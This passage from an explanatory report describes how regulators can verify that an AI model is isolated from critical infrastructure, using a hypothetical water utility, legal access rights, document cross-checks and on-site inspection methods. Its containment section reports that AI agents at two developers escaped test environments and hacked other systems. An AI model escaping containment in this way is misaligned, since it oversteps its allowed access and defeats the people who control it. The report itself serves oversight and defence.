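The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a much stronger right of entry. It stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants, and its rules require plants to give them the same immediate, unfettered access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation-safety checks. A separate rule requires plants to protect their safety and security computers from cyberattack, following a plan the NRC has approved. An inspector at Diablo Canyon could ask which networks the Neutron server connects to, then inspect the connections and the barriers between those networks in person. Atomic Canyon's briefings to the NRC may be voluntary, but PG&E, as the plant's licence holder, must let inspectors in.

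American water companies face far less federal scrutiny of their networks. Under a 2018 law, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so, but they don't have to send it the assessment. In March 2023 the EPA told states to cover cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. It withdrew the instruction that October, after several states and water industry groups sued. If the invented utility were American, the EPA might hold its certificate and no other document about its network.

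### Montana's risk policy

Montana chose an even lighter rule. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a section of the Montana Code Annotated, requires anyone who deploys a critical AI system that fully or partly controls critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The deployer writes the policy "after deploying the system" and must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan the deployer prepared under federal requirements is enough. The section doesn't require the deployer to file the policy with anyone or give any official the right to inspect the plant.

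MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that the bill's first version had a stronger requirement: deployers had to be able to switch off the AI system's control of the infrastructure and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this. A reviewer could have tested it by watching an operator make the switch, though that wouldn't have proved isolation.

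The act also leaves out isolation claims almost by definition. It applies only where the AI system at least partly controls the facility and makes, or substantially affects, consequential decisions. An operator that believes its AI system is isolated would conclude that the act does not apply and write no policy. The act does not make anyone responsible for checking whether that belief is correct.

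### Access by agreement

Some reviewers get inside a company because the company invites them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

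OpenAI described a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is a little too favorable to both arrangements, because a bank can't choose its examiner or decline to renew the visit, whereas a company that grants access by contract presumably can. Redaction is also a bigger problem for isolation claims than for most subjects, because a developer would have good reason to black out network details. A public report might therefore confirm that the assessors looked at the connections without revealing what they found. A regulator who relies on such a report should ask for the full version, or at least for a description of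 what the company removed.

A third arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against. Because the companies hire the auditors, the contracts will probably determine who can edit or withhold the findings.

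None of this gives a reviewer access to a customer's plant. Anthropic can let METR into its own offices and systems, but not into a customer's pumping station. Assessors inside a developer could still check the developer's side of an isolation claim, such as whether a product opens support connections, what tools an update adds, and how well the company contains its own tests. This would help verify the invented utility's statement on vendor access and updates, but only if the vendor is one of these companies or builds on one of their models.

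### The Commission's questions about containment

When a developer tests an AI agent in a closed environment, it is claiming that its own premises are isolated. Some of those claims failed in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

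The Next Web reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts this testing beyond the Act's reach. Article 2(8) does exclude research, testing and development before an AI system or model goes on the market, which helps the companies in cases where the escaped agent ran on an unreleased model. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but this may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that broke out of a laboratory test doesn't fit that definition well.

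The Commission has a better argument in Article 55. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. It's hard to see what the word "development" would add if everything before release were exempt. The exclusion also stops applying to a model once it is on the market, so the Commission could more easily reach tests of released models. It has had the power to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500. But even a successful case would cover only the developer's test environment, not a customer's network.

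### Why regulators start with paper, and what that misses

There are strong practical reasons to start with documents. If an inspector and a network specialist could visit two of the invented utility's 120 locations a day, seeing all of them would take 60 working days. Operators have reason to worry about stolen network diagrams, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. Documents can also carry legal weight, because a company can be fined for giving the AI Office misleading information. That makes a signed statement more reliable than marketing material.

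However, fines work against lies, and an isolation claim can be false without anyone lying. If a contractor left a modem in a cabinet without the utility's knowledge, the utility will sign an accurate copy of a diagram that omits the modem, and the next document it sends will repeat the mistake.

Most of these rules also require some evidence of a problem before an authority can look more closely. An authority needs "sufficient reason" to reopen a classification under Article 80, and signs of a breach to inspect an important entity under NIS2. If the only documents are a statement of purpose and a letter from the vendor, they're unlikely to provide either. Employees and members of the public can complain under Article 85, which helps if somebody has noticed a problem. The AI Act's high-risk rules require a report within two days of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,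 but that report comes only after the disruption. NIS2 allows random checks of essential entities, which don't require prior evidence and give operators a reason to look for connections such as a modem before an inspection.

The secrecy argument may actually favour a visit, because an inspector who reads the full diagram in the operator's office doesn't create a copy that someone could steal. The AI Act already requires law enforcement agencies that develop certain high-risk systems themselves to keep the technical documentation on their premises, and lets only officials with the right security clearance see it. There is no obvious reason a water regulator couldn't agree similar terms.

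Cost is a harder objection, but regulators can improve on a paper review without visiting every location, and they don't have to pay for everything. Besides the NIS2 rule on audit costs, the AI Office can reclaim the full cost of its enforcement work where it finds a breach. Expertise may be scarcer than money. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that Germany has made the Bundesnetzagentur its central AI Act supervisor. That agency already regulates the country's electricity and gas networks, whereas an authority that mainly polices consumer products would have more to learn about infrastructure equipment.

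For the invented utility, the regulator relies on its network-security powers rather than the AI Act. It asks to read the full network diagram, the firewall's change history and the approval log at the utility's offices, without taking copies, and reserves the right to visit any of the 120 locations without notice. The vendor is in another country and has no duty to the water regulator, so the utility uses its purchase contract to request a list of every support connection and software update since 1 June.

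## Checking the documents against each other

Nearly all the documents that the regulator's reviewer has from the invented utility were written by people who believe the assistant is isolated, so reading each one on its own would mostly show what those people believe. Comparing the documents is more useful, because two people who kept records for different reasons are less likely to have made the same mistake.

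### The order of the review

1. **Match documents to statements.** The reviewer puts each document beside the statement it could refute. The utility's original pack had nothing on accounts, files or people, so the reviewer asks for records on those first.
2. **Date each document.** Who made it, when, and from what? The claim runs from 1 June to 30 November 2026. A diagram that somebody last edited in February 2025 can't show anything the utility connected when it installed the assistant.
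3. **Ask for raw exports.** These replace the summaries in the pack.
4. **Compare the exports** with each other and with the diagram.
5. **Compare them with records that people kept for other purposes**, such as invoices.
6. **Write down each contradiction**, and what it might mean, before asking the utility about it. The utility will usually have a reasonable-sounding explanation, which is easier to judge against a list the reviewer has already made. The reviewer then asks for evidence of the explanation too.
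7. **Choose what to inspect**, starting with whatever is still unexplained.

A raw export is a file that a machine produces from its own settings or records, such as the list of rules a firewall is currently applying. Someone writing a summary chooses what to include, and will leave out any rule they have forgotten.

| Raw export | What it replaces | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rules, with their change history | A description of permitted traffic | Rules that staff loosened during the claim period, and "temporary" rules with no end date |
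| Device inventory from the network equipment | The network diagram | Devices that appear in one but not the other |
| Account lists from the login server and the control-room computers | An access policy | Shared logins, logins of people who have left, and any login for the assistant |
| Change tickets, the records staff open before altering a system | An assurance that changes follow a procedure | Changes with no ticket |

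An administrator can still filter an export before handing it over, and an inventory made by scanning a network misses any device that was off at the time. The reviewer can guard against filtering by watching the administrator run the export. The US Defense Contract Management Agency, which checks defence suppliers' cybersecurity, rates a supplier's self-assessment as "basic", a document review as medium confidence and over-the-shoulder validation as high confidence (DCMA, 2020).

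### Records kept for other purposes

The phone bill is a good check on a network engineer's diagram, because the finance clerk who pays it has no reason to think about isolation and will probably question a charge that looks wrong.

- **Telecom invoices** list the lines the utility pays for, often with an address or a site code.
- **Support contracts** can imply a connection. If a supplier promises to diagnose faults remotely within two hours, it must have some way in.
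- **Purchase orders** show modems, wireless adapters and USB drives.
- **Cloud bills** can show that a product isn't where the utility thinks it is. If a monthly charge rises and falls with the number of work orders, part of the assistant may be running off site, and the agreed definition of "the assistant" is wrong.
- **Consultants' reports** may list problems that never made it into the documents for the regulator.

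It's better to ask for a full year of complete invoices than for "the lines connected to the control network", because answering the narrower request requires someone at the utility to know which lines those are, which is in doubt.

These records mostly cover what the utility pays for. A pump manufacturer may build a modem into its product and pay for the line itself, in which case the utility never gets a bill.

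### Which contradictions matter

With 120 locations, the reviewer should expect dozens of mismatches, and most will be clerical. For example, one pump may have two names, or the inventory may still list a station that closed years ago. A mismatch matters if any plausible explanation for it would add a path from the assistant to the control system, or if it shows that a document didn't describe the utility during the claim period.

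| Contradiction | Statement at risk | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The utility pays for a data line at a location where the diagram shows no outside link | Network, and vendor access | The SIM card is sitting in a drawer |
| A firewall rule is in force but has no change ticket | Network | Staff made an emergency change and filed the ticket elsewhere |
| Somebody used a login after its owner had left the company | Accounts | A colleague took over the login for a routine task |
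| The vendor's update list has a version that the utility's own records lack | Vendor access and updates | The vendor released the update but the utility never installed it |
| A technician's time sheet shows a finished job before the planner approved it | People | The technician entered the wrong date |

Some documents look suspect even before the reviewer compares them with others. A **stale** document may name staff who have left or list 118 locations instead of 120. A **copied** document may have another company's name in its file properties or describe equipment the utility doesn't own. A **purpose-written** document may date from the week after the regulator's letter, repeat its wording and have no earlier versions.

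Writing something new for a regulator isn't dishonest, and the utility may never have needed a statement about its assistant before. The reviewer should ask what the author worked from, because a new document based only on the old diagram adds no evidence.

### The extra line on the phone bill

The utility's September telecom invoice lists 64 mobile lines. Of these, 63 match phones the utility has issued to staff. The other is a data-only line labelled "PS57 support". Location 57 is a pumping station, and the network diagram shows only one link there, the utility's own cable to the control network.

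The year's other invoices show that the line used about 3 megabytes in most months, which is what an idle device might use to stay connected, but 900 megabytes in July. The pump manufacturer's support contract requires the manufacturer to offer remote diagnosis within two hours. A maintenance record from 14 July shows that the manufacturer fixed a controller fault at location 57, yet the station's visitor log has no entry for that day. Together, these records suggest that the manufacturer connected to the controller through a modem, though none of them proves much alone.

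This matters most for the network statement, because a modem at location 57 would be a way around the firewall. The line is also relevant to the statement that no support connection gave the assistant a route in.

The utility may object that the line is for pumps and has nothing to do with AI. That's true of its purpose, but the statement is about what the assistant could reach. The invoice doesn't refute the statement either, because nobody has shown that the assistant's server could get to the modem. For now the network statement is unsupported, and the reviewer has some questions to ask:

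- What device holds the SIM card, and what is it plugged into?
- Does the device accept connections from anywhere on the internet, or only from the manufacturer's own network?
- Could the assistant's server open a connection to the modem or to the manufacturer's support website between June and November?
- Does any file the assistant can read contain a login for that website?
- Where else has the manufacturer installed a modem, including any that it pays for itself?
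- What did the person who drew the diagram work from?

The manufacturer answers that it fitted modems at 14 locations and pays for 13 of the lines itself. The utility has paid for the line at location 57 since a trial several years ago. So the reviewer found one of the 14 modems from the phone bill and the other 13 only by asking the manufacturer.

At two locations a day, an inspector could visit all 14 in seven working days. The other 106 locations may also have modems. The diagram was wrong about 14 stations, so it is now weaker evidence about the rest, and other manufacturers' equipment may include modems too.

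### How often the paper has been wrong

In May 2011 Sean McGurk, a Department of Homeland Security official, told a U.S. House hearing that in hundreds of security assessments of private companies, his department had never found a control network that was separated from the business network. It found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

This result is alarming, but it doesn't show how often documents are wrong about isolation, because McGurk did not say how many of the companies had believed or claimed that their networks were separate. The assessments were voluntary, and companies sometimes asked for help because they already had an intruder, so the sample may have included a disproportionate number of troubled networks. The testimony is also fifteen years old.

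A July 2025 advisory by CISA and the US Coast Guard describes a more recent case. An unnamed critical infrastructure organisation had invited them to search its networks for intruders. They found none, but discovered that an ordinary user account on an office computer could open a connection into the network of the organisation's supervisory control system. The computers that the organisation had designated as the secure way into that network lacked the protection and monitoring such machines need. To a reviewer who saw only documents, a list of those computers would have looked like good evidence of segmentation.

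The team also found administrator passwords in readable files, which an exported account list would not reveal. The organisation's logs were too sparse for the team to complete its planned search, so an absence of suspicious entries would have meant little. The case covers a single organisation that had volunteered, so it shows how a written description can fail but not how often.

The best numbers come from US defence contractors, who must meet 110 security requirements for protecting sensitive information. They score themselves on a scale from -203 to 110 and report the result to the government, which has checked some of them. In 2022 John Ellis, an official at the Defense Contract Management Agency, described about 300 of these checks. Only 25% of the companies met all 110 requirements, according to Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*.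 But Ellis said "an awful lot" of the self-reported scores were very high.

The 75% would include a company that missed one requirement and honestly reported a score just below 110, so it can't be read as the share of contractors that filed false reports. The 300 companies may also not be typical of the roughly 20,000 that had reported scores. An earlier, much smaller audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General picked 26 of 12,075 contractors without statistical sampling and assessed the security controls of nine. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that this 2019 audit found inconsistent protection and led the department to start a programme for verifying contractors' compliance.

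*US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026), by Infosecurity Magazine, covers a survey of 302 contractors. Their average score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, but the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. MeriTalk (2026) adds that the average was -25 in 2022 and that only 67% of those surveyed had submitted a score. Of those that had been through an outside assessment, 63% passed on the first attempt, although nearly all had used advisers to prepare. A company that sells compliance services commissioned the survey, so it had an interest in finding problems.

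The reviewer can't apply any of these figures to the utility's diagram, because they concern data protection or networks in general, and the people involved had different reasons to get things wrong. But the figures suggest that a reviewer shouldn't treat an unchecked self-description as reliable just because its author signed it.

### The Nimrod safety case

A document can also be wrong because everyone who works on it expects the same answer. On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for this type of aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the government-commissioned inquiry into the loss.

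The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. In his view, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, according to extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

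People at a utility can easily make the same assumption, because the assistant has run since June without touching a pump and the firewall has been there for years. If they then look for documents that support the network statement, they will find the diagram, the rule list and the vendor's letter, and will have no reason to open a phone bill.

For each statement, the reviewer asks what record would exist if it were false and looks for that record. If a developer says a system has no modem, for example, the reviewer looks for bills for one, since somebody would be paying for it. It helps to give one person the job of finding contradictions and to judge their work by how hard they looked, since even a thorough search may find none.

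The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and was still flawed, so hiring one is not enough by itself. Length is not a good sign either. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a lecture that his review recommended discouraging the widespread use of PowerPoint. A reviewer of isolation claims could reasonably do the same, since a slide showing two boxes with a firewall between them would leave out details like the fourteen modems.

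### The case for documents

Even with this record, it would be a mistake for a regulator to skip the documents and go straight to the pumping stations, partly because of cost. The US government estimates that a small defence contractor spends about $388,600 per certification if it can assess itself and $593,800 if it needs an outside assessor, according to MeriTalk. Both figures cover the whole cost of compliance, so the difference of roughly $205,000 isn't simply the assessor's fee. But the Pentagon cited costs like these when it began a review of the certification programme in July 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the phase that would have made outside assessments more common and kept the self-assessments.

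Documents also record what was claimed and when. A manager who says in a meeting that the networks are separate may later recall saying something milder. A dated diagram doesn't change, so anyone can compare it with what an inspector finds two years later. The defence contractor LOGZONE reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, but scored -170 when the government assessed it in February 2024 (Sidley, *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor*, 2026). The Justice Department could build a case on the difference because the earlier score was on file.

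The strongest reason is liability under the US False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can owe several times the government's loss. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself just by not checking its claims. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that two defence and aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million. It is the department's largest recovery in a cybersecurity case under the False Claims Act, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). The government alleged that ILC had billed it while knowing that required security measures were missing, and that consultants had told the company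 dozens were not in place. ILC's former director of security, who had raised concerns internally, brought the case and will receive $2.35 million.

According to *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (Legal 500, 2026), the companies allegedly had no system security plans for long periods. This bears directly on isolation because the plans should have described their systems' connections to other systems. The government did not allege any particular cyberattack or data breach. ILC did not admit liability, and its parent company said it had resolved the issues before settling (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*).

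Whistleblowers started the cases behind 11 of the 17 settlements under the department's cybersecurity fraud initiative, by Arnold & Porter's count. The reviewer should therefore talk to the utility's security staff as well as reading the documents, and should ask whether anyone objected to the wording of the claim. LOGZONE's case had no whistleblower. National Law Review's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that the government's own assessment exposed the gap.

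Liability is a limited and slow safeguard. The False Claims Act covers money claimed from the federal government, so a water company that misleads its regulator would usually have to answer under another law. LOGZONE's settlement came in June 2026, more than four and a half years after the company reported the perfect score. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*, the claims are allegations only, and there has been no determination of liability.

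The regulator can get most of this benefit with little effort by asking a named manager to sign and date each of the six statements and to state who checked it and how. A manager who has to write "checked against the 2025 diagram" may well decide to check again.

### What the paper can settle

Comparing documents can be enough to show that a statement is false, with no site visit needed. The utility's planners approved 1,020 of the assistant's work orders between June and November. Technicians' time sheets show that they finished six of those jobs before the approval, and the storeroom's records of the parts they collected confirm the dates. So the statement that a planner checked every order before a technician acted on it is false. The utility can correct the statement to include the six exceptions, and the regulator can ask what those jobs were.

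Reviewing documents can't confirm that an AI system has no path to critical infrastructure. The diagram, inventory, invoices and firewall rules could all agree even if someone had secretly installed a modem and paid for it themselves. Agreement is stronger evidence when the records come from separate sources and when a false statement would probably have left a trace in one of them.

Some statements are harder to test from documents than others. An export can show the firewall's rules when the administrator ran it, and a good change history can show how they changed over six months. But the network audit has to work out which machines those rules let the assistant reach, possibly through several others. The approval log shows that a planner clicked "approve" but doesn't show whether the planner read the draft.

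The reviewer finds no contradiction in the utility's records on copied readings, accounts or software updates, and marks those claims "not refuted", a weaker result than "confirmed". The utility has no records of what is on its engineering laptops, so there is no evidence for or against the statement on files. The network statement and the part of the vendor statement about support connections depend on what is plugged in at the 14 pumping stations, so someone will have to inspect the stations.

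## Inspecting physical separation

The inspection should cover more than the 14 modems, because the diagram that left them out may leave out other things too. Incomplete records are common. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government lab, ran threat-hunting visits at energy sites in its 2024 and 2025 fiscal years and reports that inventories were missing devices and networks (INL, 2026). Outside companies often helped manage the equipment, so its owners had a limited view of it.

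### Treating the diagram as a declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long dealt with a similar problem. A country with a full safeguards agreement declares the design of each nuclear facility to the agency. Inspectors walk through the building and look for differences from that design, such as an undeclared pipe. They return during the facility's life because owners alter buildings.

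The utility's network diagram can serve the same purpose if the utility commits to it first. The reviewer asks the utility to correct the diagram, adding the 14 modems and anything else it now knows about, and a named manager signs and dates the result. Anything the inspectors then find that isn't on the diagram is a discrepancy. Otherwise, the utility could update the diagram after each visit so that it always appeared to match.

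Inspectors have to compare the diagram with the equipment in the room in both directions. Locating each device shown on the diagram only confirms that the declared equipment exists. To find undeclared equipment, they have to list everything in the room and look for each item on the diagram.

### How US nuclear inspectors work

The US rule on computer security at nuclear plants, 10 CFR 73.54, requires each plant to work out which computers and networks its NRC-approved security plan has to cover (eCFR, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*). The plant can keep the analysis and procedures behind the plan on site, where NRC staff may inspect them.

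Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable way to comply. The commission issued the current version, Revision 1, through NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023). The public draft of that revision, NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), describes a physical check that also suits other industries, and the steps below borrow from it. A draft Revision 2, one of NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), followed in June 2026.

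Inspectors follow NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10, Cybersecurity* (2026). Two inspectors and a technical specialist spend one week at each plant every three years. They examine three critical systems, which they choose mainly by how much harm a failure could do. They also check the devices that separate security levels, such as firewalls and one-way gateways, and how staff handle portable media.

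A plant can cut the inspection from about 70 hours to about 45 by staging a realistic cyberattack on a virtual copy of its network while inspectors watch. The copy has to match the real configuration reasonably well. The exercise is a good test of whether staff would notice an intruder, but it is weak evidence of isolation. Engineers build the copy from what they know is there, so it would not include a forgotten modem.

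The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) describes the critical systems at US nuclear plants as isolated from external networks, including the internet. Inspectors recorded 339 deficiencies at those plants between January 2022 and September 2025, across 73 security controls. Most of these may not involve a connection to an outside network, and some plants told the auditors that many findings came from unclear guidance, which inspectors interpret inconsistently. Even so, specialist inspections keep finding problems in an industry with far stricter rules than the water sector.

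The NRC inspected plants every two years until 2025. It now inspects them every three years, which cuts the annual number of inspections from 27 to 19. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed NRC rule whose comment period closed in July, came with plans to drop about 19% of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 so that plants can focus more on safety and security than on general "cybersecurity hygiene". The longer gap between inspections probably matters more for isolation claims than the shorter list of controls, because a contractor could install a link and remove it between inspections.

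A water regulator can copy the NRC's inspection method but not how it chooses what to inspect. A nuclear plant is a single guarded site with specialists on hand, so inspecting three systems in depth makes sense. The hypothetical utility has 120 sites, most of them locked and unstaffed, and a modem at even the least important one could give access to the shared control network.

### A visit, step by step

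The inspectors start at the utility's main site, where the business and control networks meet, then go on to the pumping stations. At each place they do the following.

1. **List the equipment.** SANS suggests recording each device's room, cabinet and rack, along with its model, serial number and software version. The model number lets the inspectors look up whether a product has a built-in radio. *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* is a government guide that encourages manufacturers to document their products fully and free of charge, above all when they sell a complete system that the buyer may never have opened.
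2. **Trace every cable that leaves.** The NRC's 2022 draft recommends starting at the protected device and working outward, following each connection to its end. At a pumping station this means starting at the pump controller. A label isn't enough, because a cable marked "spare" may be live. Where a cable disappears into a wall, an electrical test can show whether two loose ends belong to the same cable.
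3. **Look for machines with two connections.** A computer with one cable to the control network and another to the business network could carry data past the firewall. So could a laptop that has a control-network cable plugged in and its Wi-Fi switched on. The inspectors look at the sockets and then ask staff to bring up the machine's network settings, since nobody can see a Wi-Fi adapter from the outside.
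4. **Search for modems and radios.** Aerials on roofs and cabinet doors are the obvious sign, followed by SIM card slots, telephone sockets and small devices in USB ports. The search should include power, air-conditioning and fire-suppression equipment, which the NRC's draft also covers. An air-conditioning unit in the control room may have its own line to the company that maintains it.
5. **Survey the radio signals.** An inspector carries a receiver that displays the strength of signals on each frequency, first outside the fence to learn the background and then from room to room. A signal that grows stronger beside one cabinet suggests a transmitter inside it.
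6. **Follow the removable media.** Asking for the USB policy produces a document, so it is better to ask a technician to show how they installed the last controller update. Where did the file come from, which drive carried it, who scanned it, and where is the drive now? The inspectors then compare the answer with the log.
7. **Check laptops, including visitors'.** The inspectors examine the utility's own engineering laptops for files from the assistant and for a history of joining other networks. For contractors, they check what the visitor log records and whether anyone looks at a laptop before its owner plugs it in.
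8. **Agree on the differences before leaving.** The inspectors and the utility's escort both sign a list of what they found. Nobody should unplug an unexplained device on the spot, because it might be keeping a pump running.

A radio survey can easily miss a modem that transmits little. The line at location 57 usually carried only about 100 kilobytes a day, which a modem can send in a few short bursts, so an inspector who walks through with a receiver for an hour may detect nothing. Leaving the receiver in place overnight makes detection more likely, as does asking the utility to switch off its known radios first.

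The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists connections to record around vital systems, including routine and emergency vendor access, networks owned by a phone company, cloud services, and links to other utilities. It is worth asking separately about emergency access, because the modem or cable for it may be kept in a cupboard until something breaks, and an inspector who looks only at what is plugged in would miss it.

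### Checking a one-way gateway

Suppose a utility replaced its firewall with a one-way gateway that sends hourly sensor readings to its business network. The claim that no data can come back would then depend on that one device, which inspectors could examine.

Inspectors first check which way the one-way device faces. The transmitter should be on the control network's side and the receiver on the business side. They then check what makes it one-way. In its 2022 draft, the NRC prefers hardware that physically enforces the direction over a software setting. The inspectors take the model number and ask the manufacturer, rather than rely on the utility's brochure, whether the product has a transmitter on one side only and whether anyone can reconfigure it. An ordinary fibre-optic link generally uses two strands, one for each direction, so a second strand between the device's two halves needs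 an explanation.

The last step is a live test, which the utility's staff should run when a fault would do no harm. They first send a harmless message in the permitted direction to check that the monitor works, then try to send one in the reverse direction. Without the first message, a failure to detect the second could mean that the monitor was set up wrongly.

Inspectors can often find a return route faster by asking how the sending computer knows that its data arrived than by running any test. Much business software expects a confirmation. Gateway products usually handle this by putting a computer on each side, so that the one on the control side issues the confirmation itself. If the utility's engineer says that the business database confirms each delivery, data is travelling back, and the inspectors need to find out how.

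Most of the trouble is likely to be around the gateway instead of inside it. The inspectors look for:

- a bypass cable that staff connect when the gateway fails, which the maintenance records may mention
- a management port on each half of the gateway, with both ports leading to the same office network
- a second gateway facing inward, which the utility may have installed to bring in software updates
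- one keyboard and screen, storage device or backup server that computers on both sides share
- the gateway supplier's own remote-support line
- sensors that both sides use

EPRI describes designs in which a plant's operating systems and monitoring systems share sensors. Sharing sensors can be safe, but some sensors accept new settings over the same wire that carries their readings. Inspectors should therefore ask whether the monitoring systems can change a sensor's settings as well as read it.

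Even if a gateway passes all of these checks, the system may not be isolated. According to the NRC's 2022 draft, a data diode alone is not adequate protection, because an attacker can bypass it through the supply chain, portable media, wireless devices or physical presence.

### How many locations to visit

Since visiting all 120 locations would take 60 working days, the regulator wants to know what a smaller number would tell it. Take a simple case first, in which 3 of the 120 locations hide a modem and the reviewer has no idea which. The inspectors pick 20 locations at random, so they leave out 100. They find nothing only if all three modems are among those 100:

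- The chance that the first modem is at an unvisited location is 100/120.
- If so, 99 unvisited locations remain out of 119, so the chance for the second is 99/119.
- In the same way, the chance for the third is 98/118.

Multiplying these gives 0.576, so the chance of finding at least one modem is 1 − 0.576, or about 42%. For any numbers, the formula is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of locations, K the number with a modem, n the number of visits, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a.

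If three of 120 locations have modems, inspectors choosing locations at random need 76 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The chance of missing all three is then (44/120) × (43/119) × (42/118), or about 0.047. Random sampling takes more visits when modems are rarer, and if only one location had a modem, the inspectors would need 114.

Visiting a random sample of sites is better at ruling out common problems than rare ones. If 15 of a utility's 120 locations had a modem, 20 random visits would still find none about 5% of the time. Finding no modems in 20 visits is therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than about 16 locations have one, but poor evidence that none do.

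The document review changes these odds a great deal. The inspectors must visit the 14 stations with known modems in any case, which leaves 106. Suppose the support contracts show that 30 of those have equipment from other suppliers who promise remote diagnosis. These are the likeliest places for more modems. If the inspectors can afford 20 further visits and 3 modems remain, the choice looks like this:

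| How the inspectors spend 20 visits | Chance of finding at least one if all 3 modems are among the 30 | Chance if all 3 are among the other 76 |
|---|---|---|
| At random across all 106 | 47% | 47% |
| All at the 30 flagged locations | 97% | 0% |
| 15 at the flagged locations, 5 elsewhere | 89% | 19% |

The third row is usually the best choice. It gives up a little of the benefit of targeting but offers some protection against a wrong guess, since a deliberately hidden modem would probably be at a location the records don't flag. The inspectors should choose the sites within each group by lottery, in front of a witness. If they instead visit convenient sites suggested by the utility, the percentages no longer apply.

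The NRC's method of choosing three systems by the harm they could cause has a similar limit. Inspectors check the systems where a fault would matter most, but their findings don't show how likely faults are in the systems they skipped.

### Whether to announce the visit

Nuclear plants are supposed to get months of notice before a cybersecurity inspection. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the NRC's timetable has inspectors send a first request for documents 120 days before they arrive, and a second request, about the specific devices they have chosen to examine, eight weeks before. But when the office audited 109 first requests, it found that 64% went out late, and a few gave the plant as little as eight days to reply.

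Advance notice lets the engineer who understands the wiring attend the inspection and gives staff time to prepare the documents. Before a 2025 inspection at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the inspection team sent its last questions on a Wednesday instead of the usual Friday. Plant staff said they felt better prepared, and the inspectors could spot potential issues early and concentrate on the riskiest areas.

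The drawback of giving two months' notice is that anyone can remove a modem in ten minutes and put it back after the inspection. A manager who clears out old equipment beforehand destroys the same evidence unintentionally. The NRC partly addresses this with resident inspectors, who work at nuclear plants all year, but water regulators have no equivalent at pumping stations.

An unannounced visit leaves the developer no time to hide a connection, but inspectors may find the building locked and no one there qualified to open an electrical cabinet safely. The IAEA compromises by giving short notice. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that allows its inspectors wider access, the notice is normally a day, but can be as little as two hours for other places on a site they are already visiting.

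The regulator can do something similar at the invented utility. It announces the three and a half weeks of inspections and the day at the main site, and asks for an escort with keys on every working day, but names each day's two stations only that morning. Afterwards it requests another month's phone bills, because a line that stopped carrying calls in the week of the announcement would suggest that someone had removed a modem.

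### What a visit can miss

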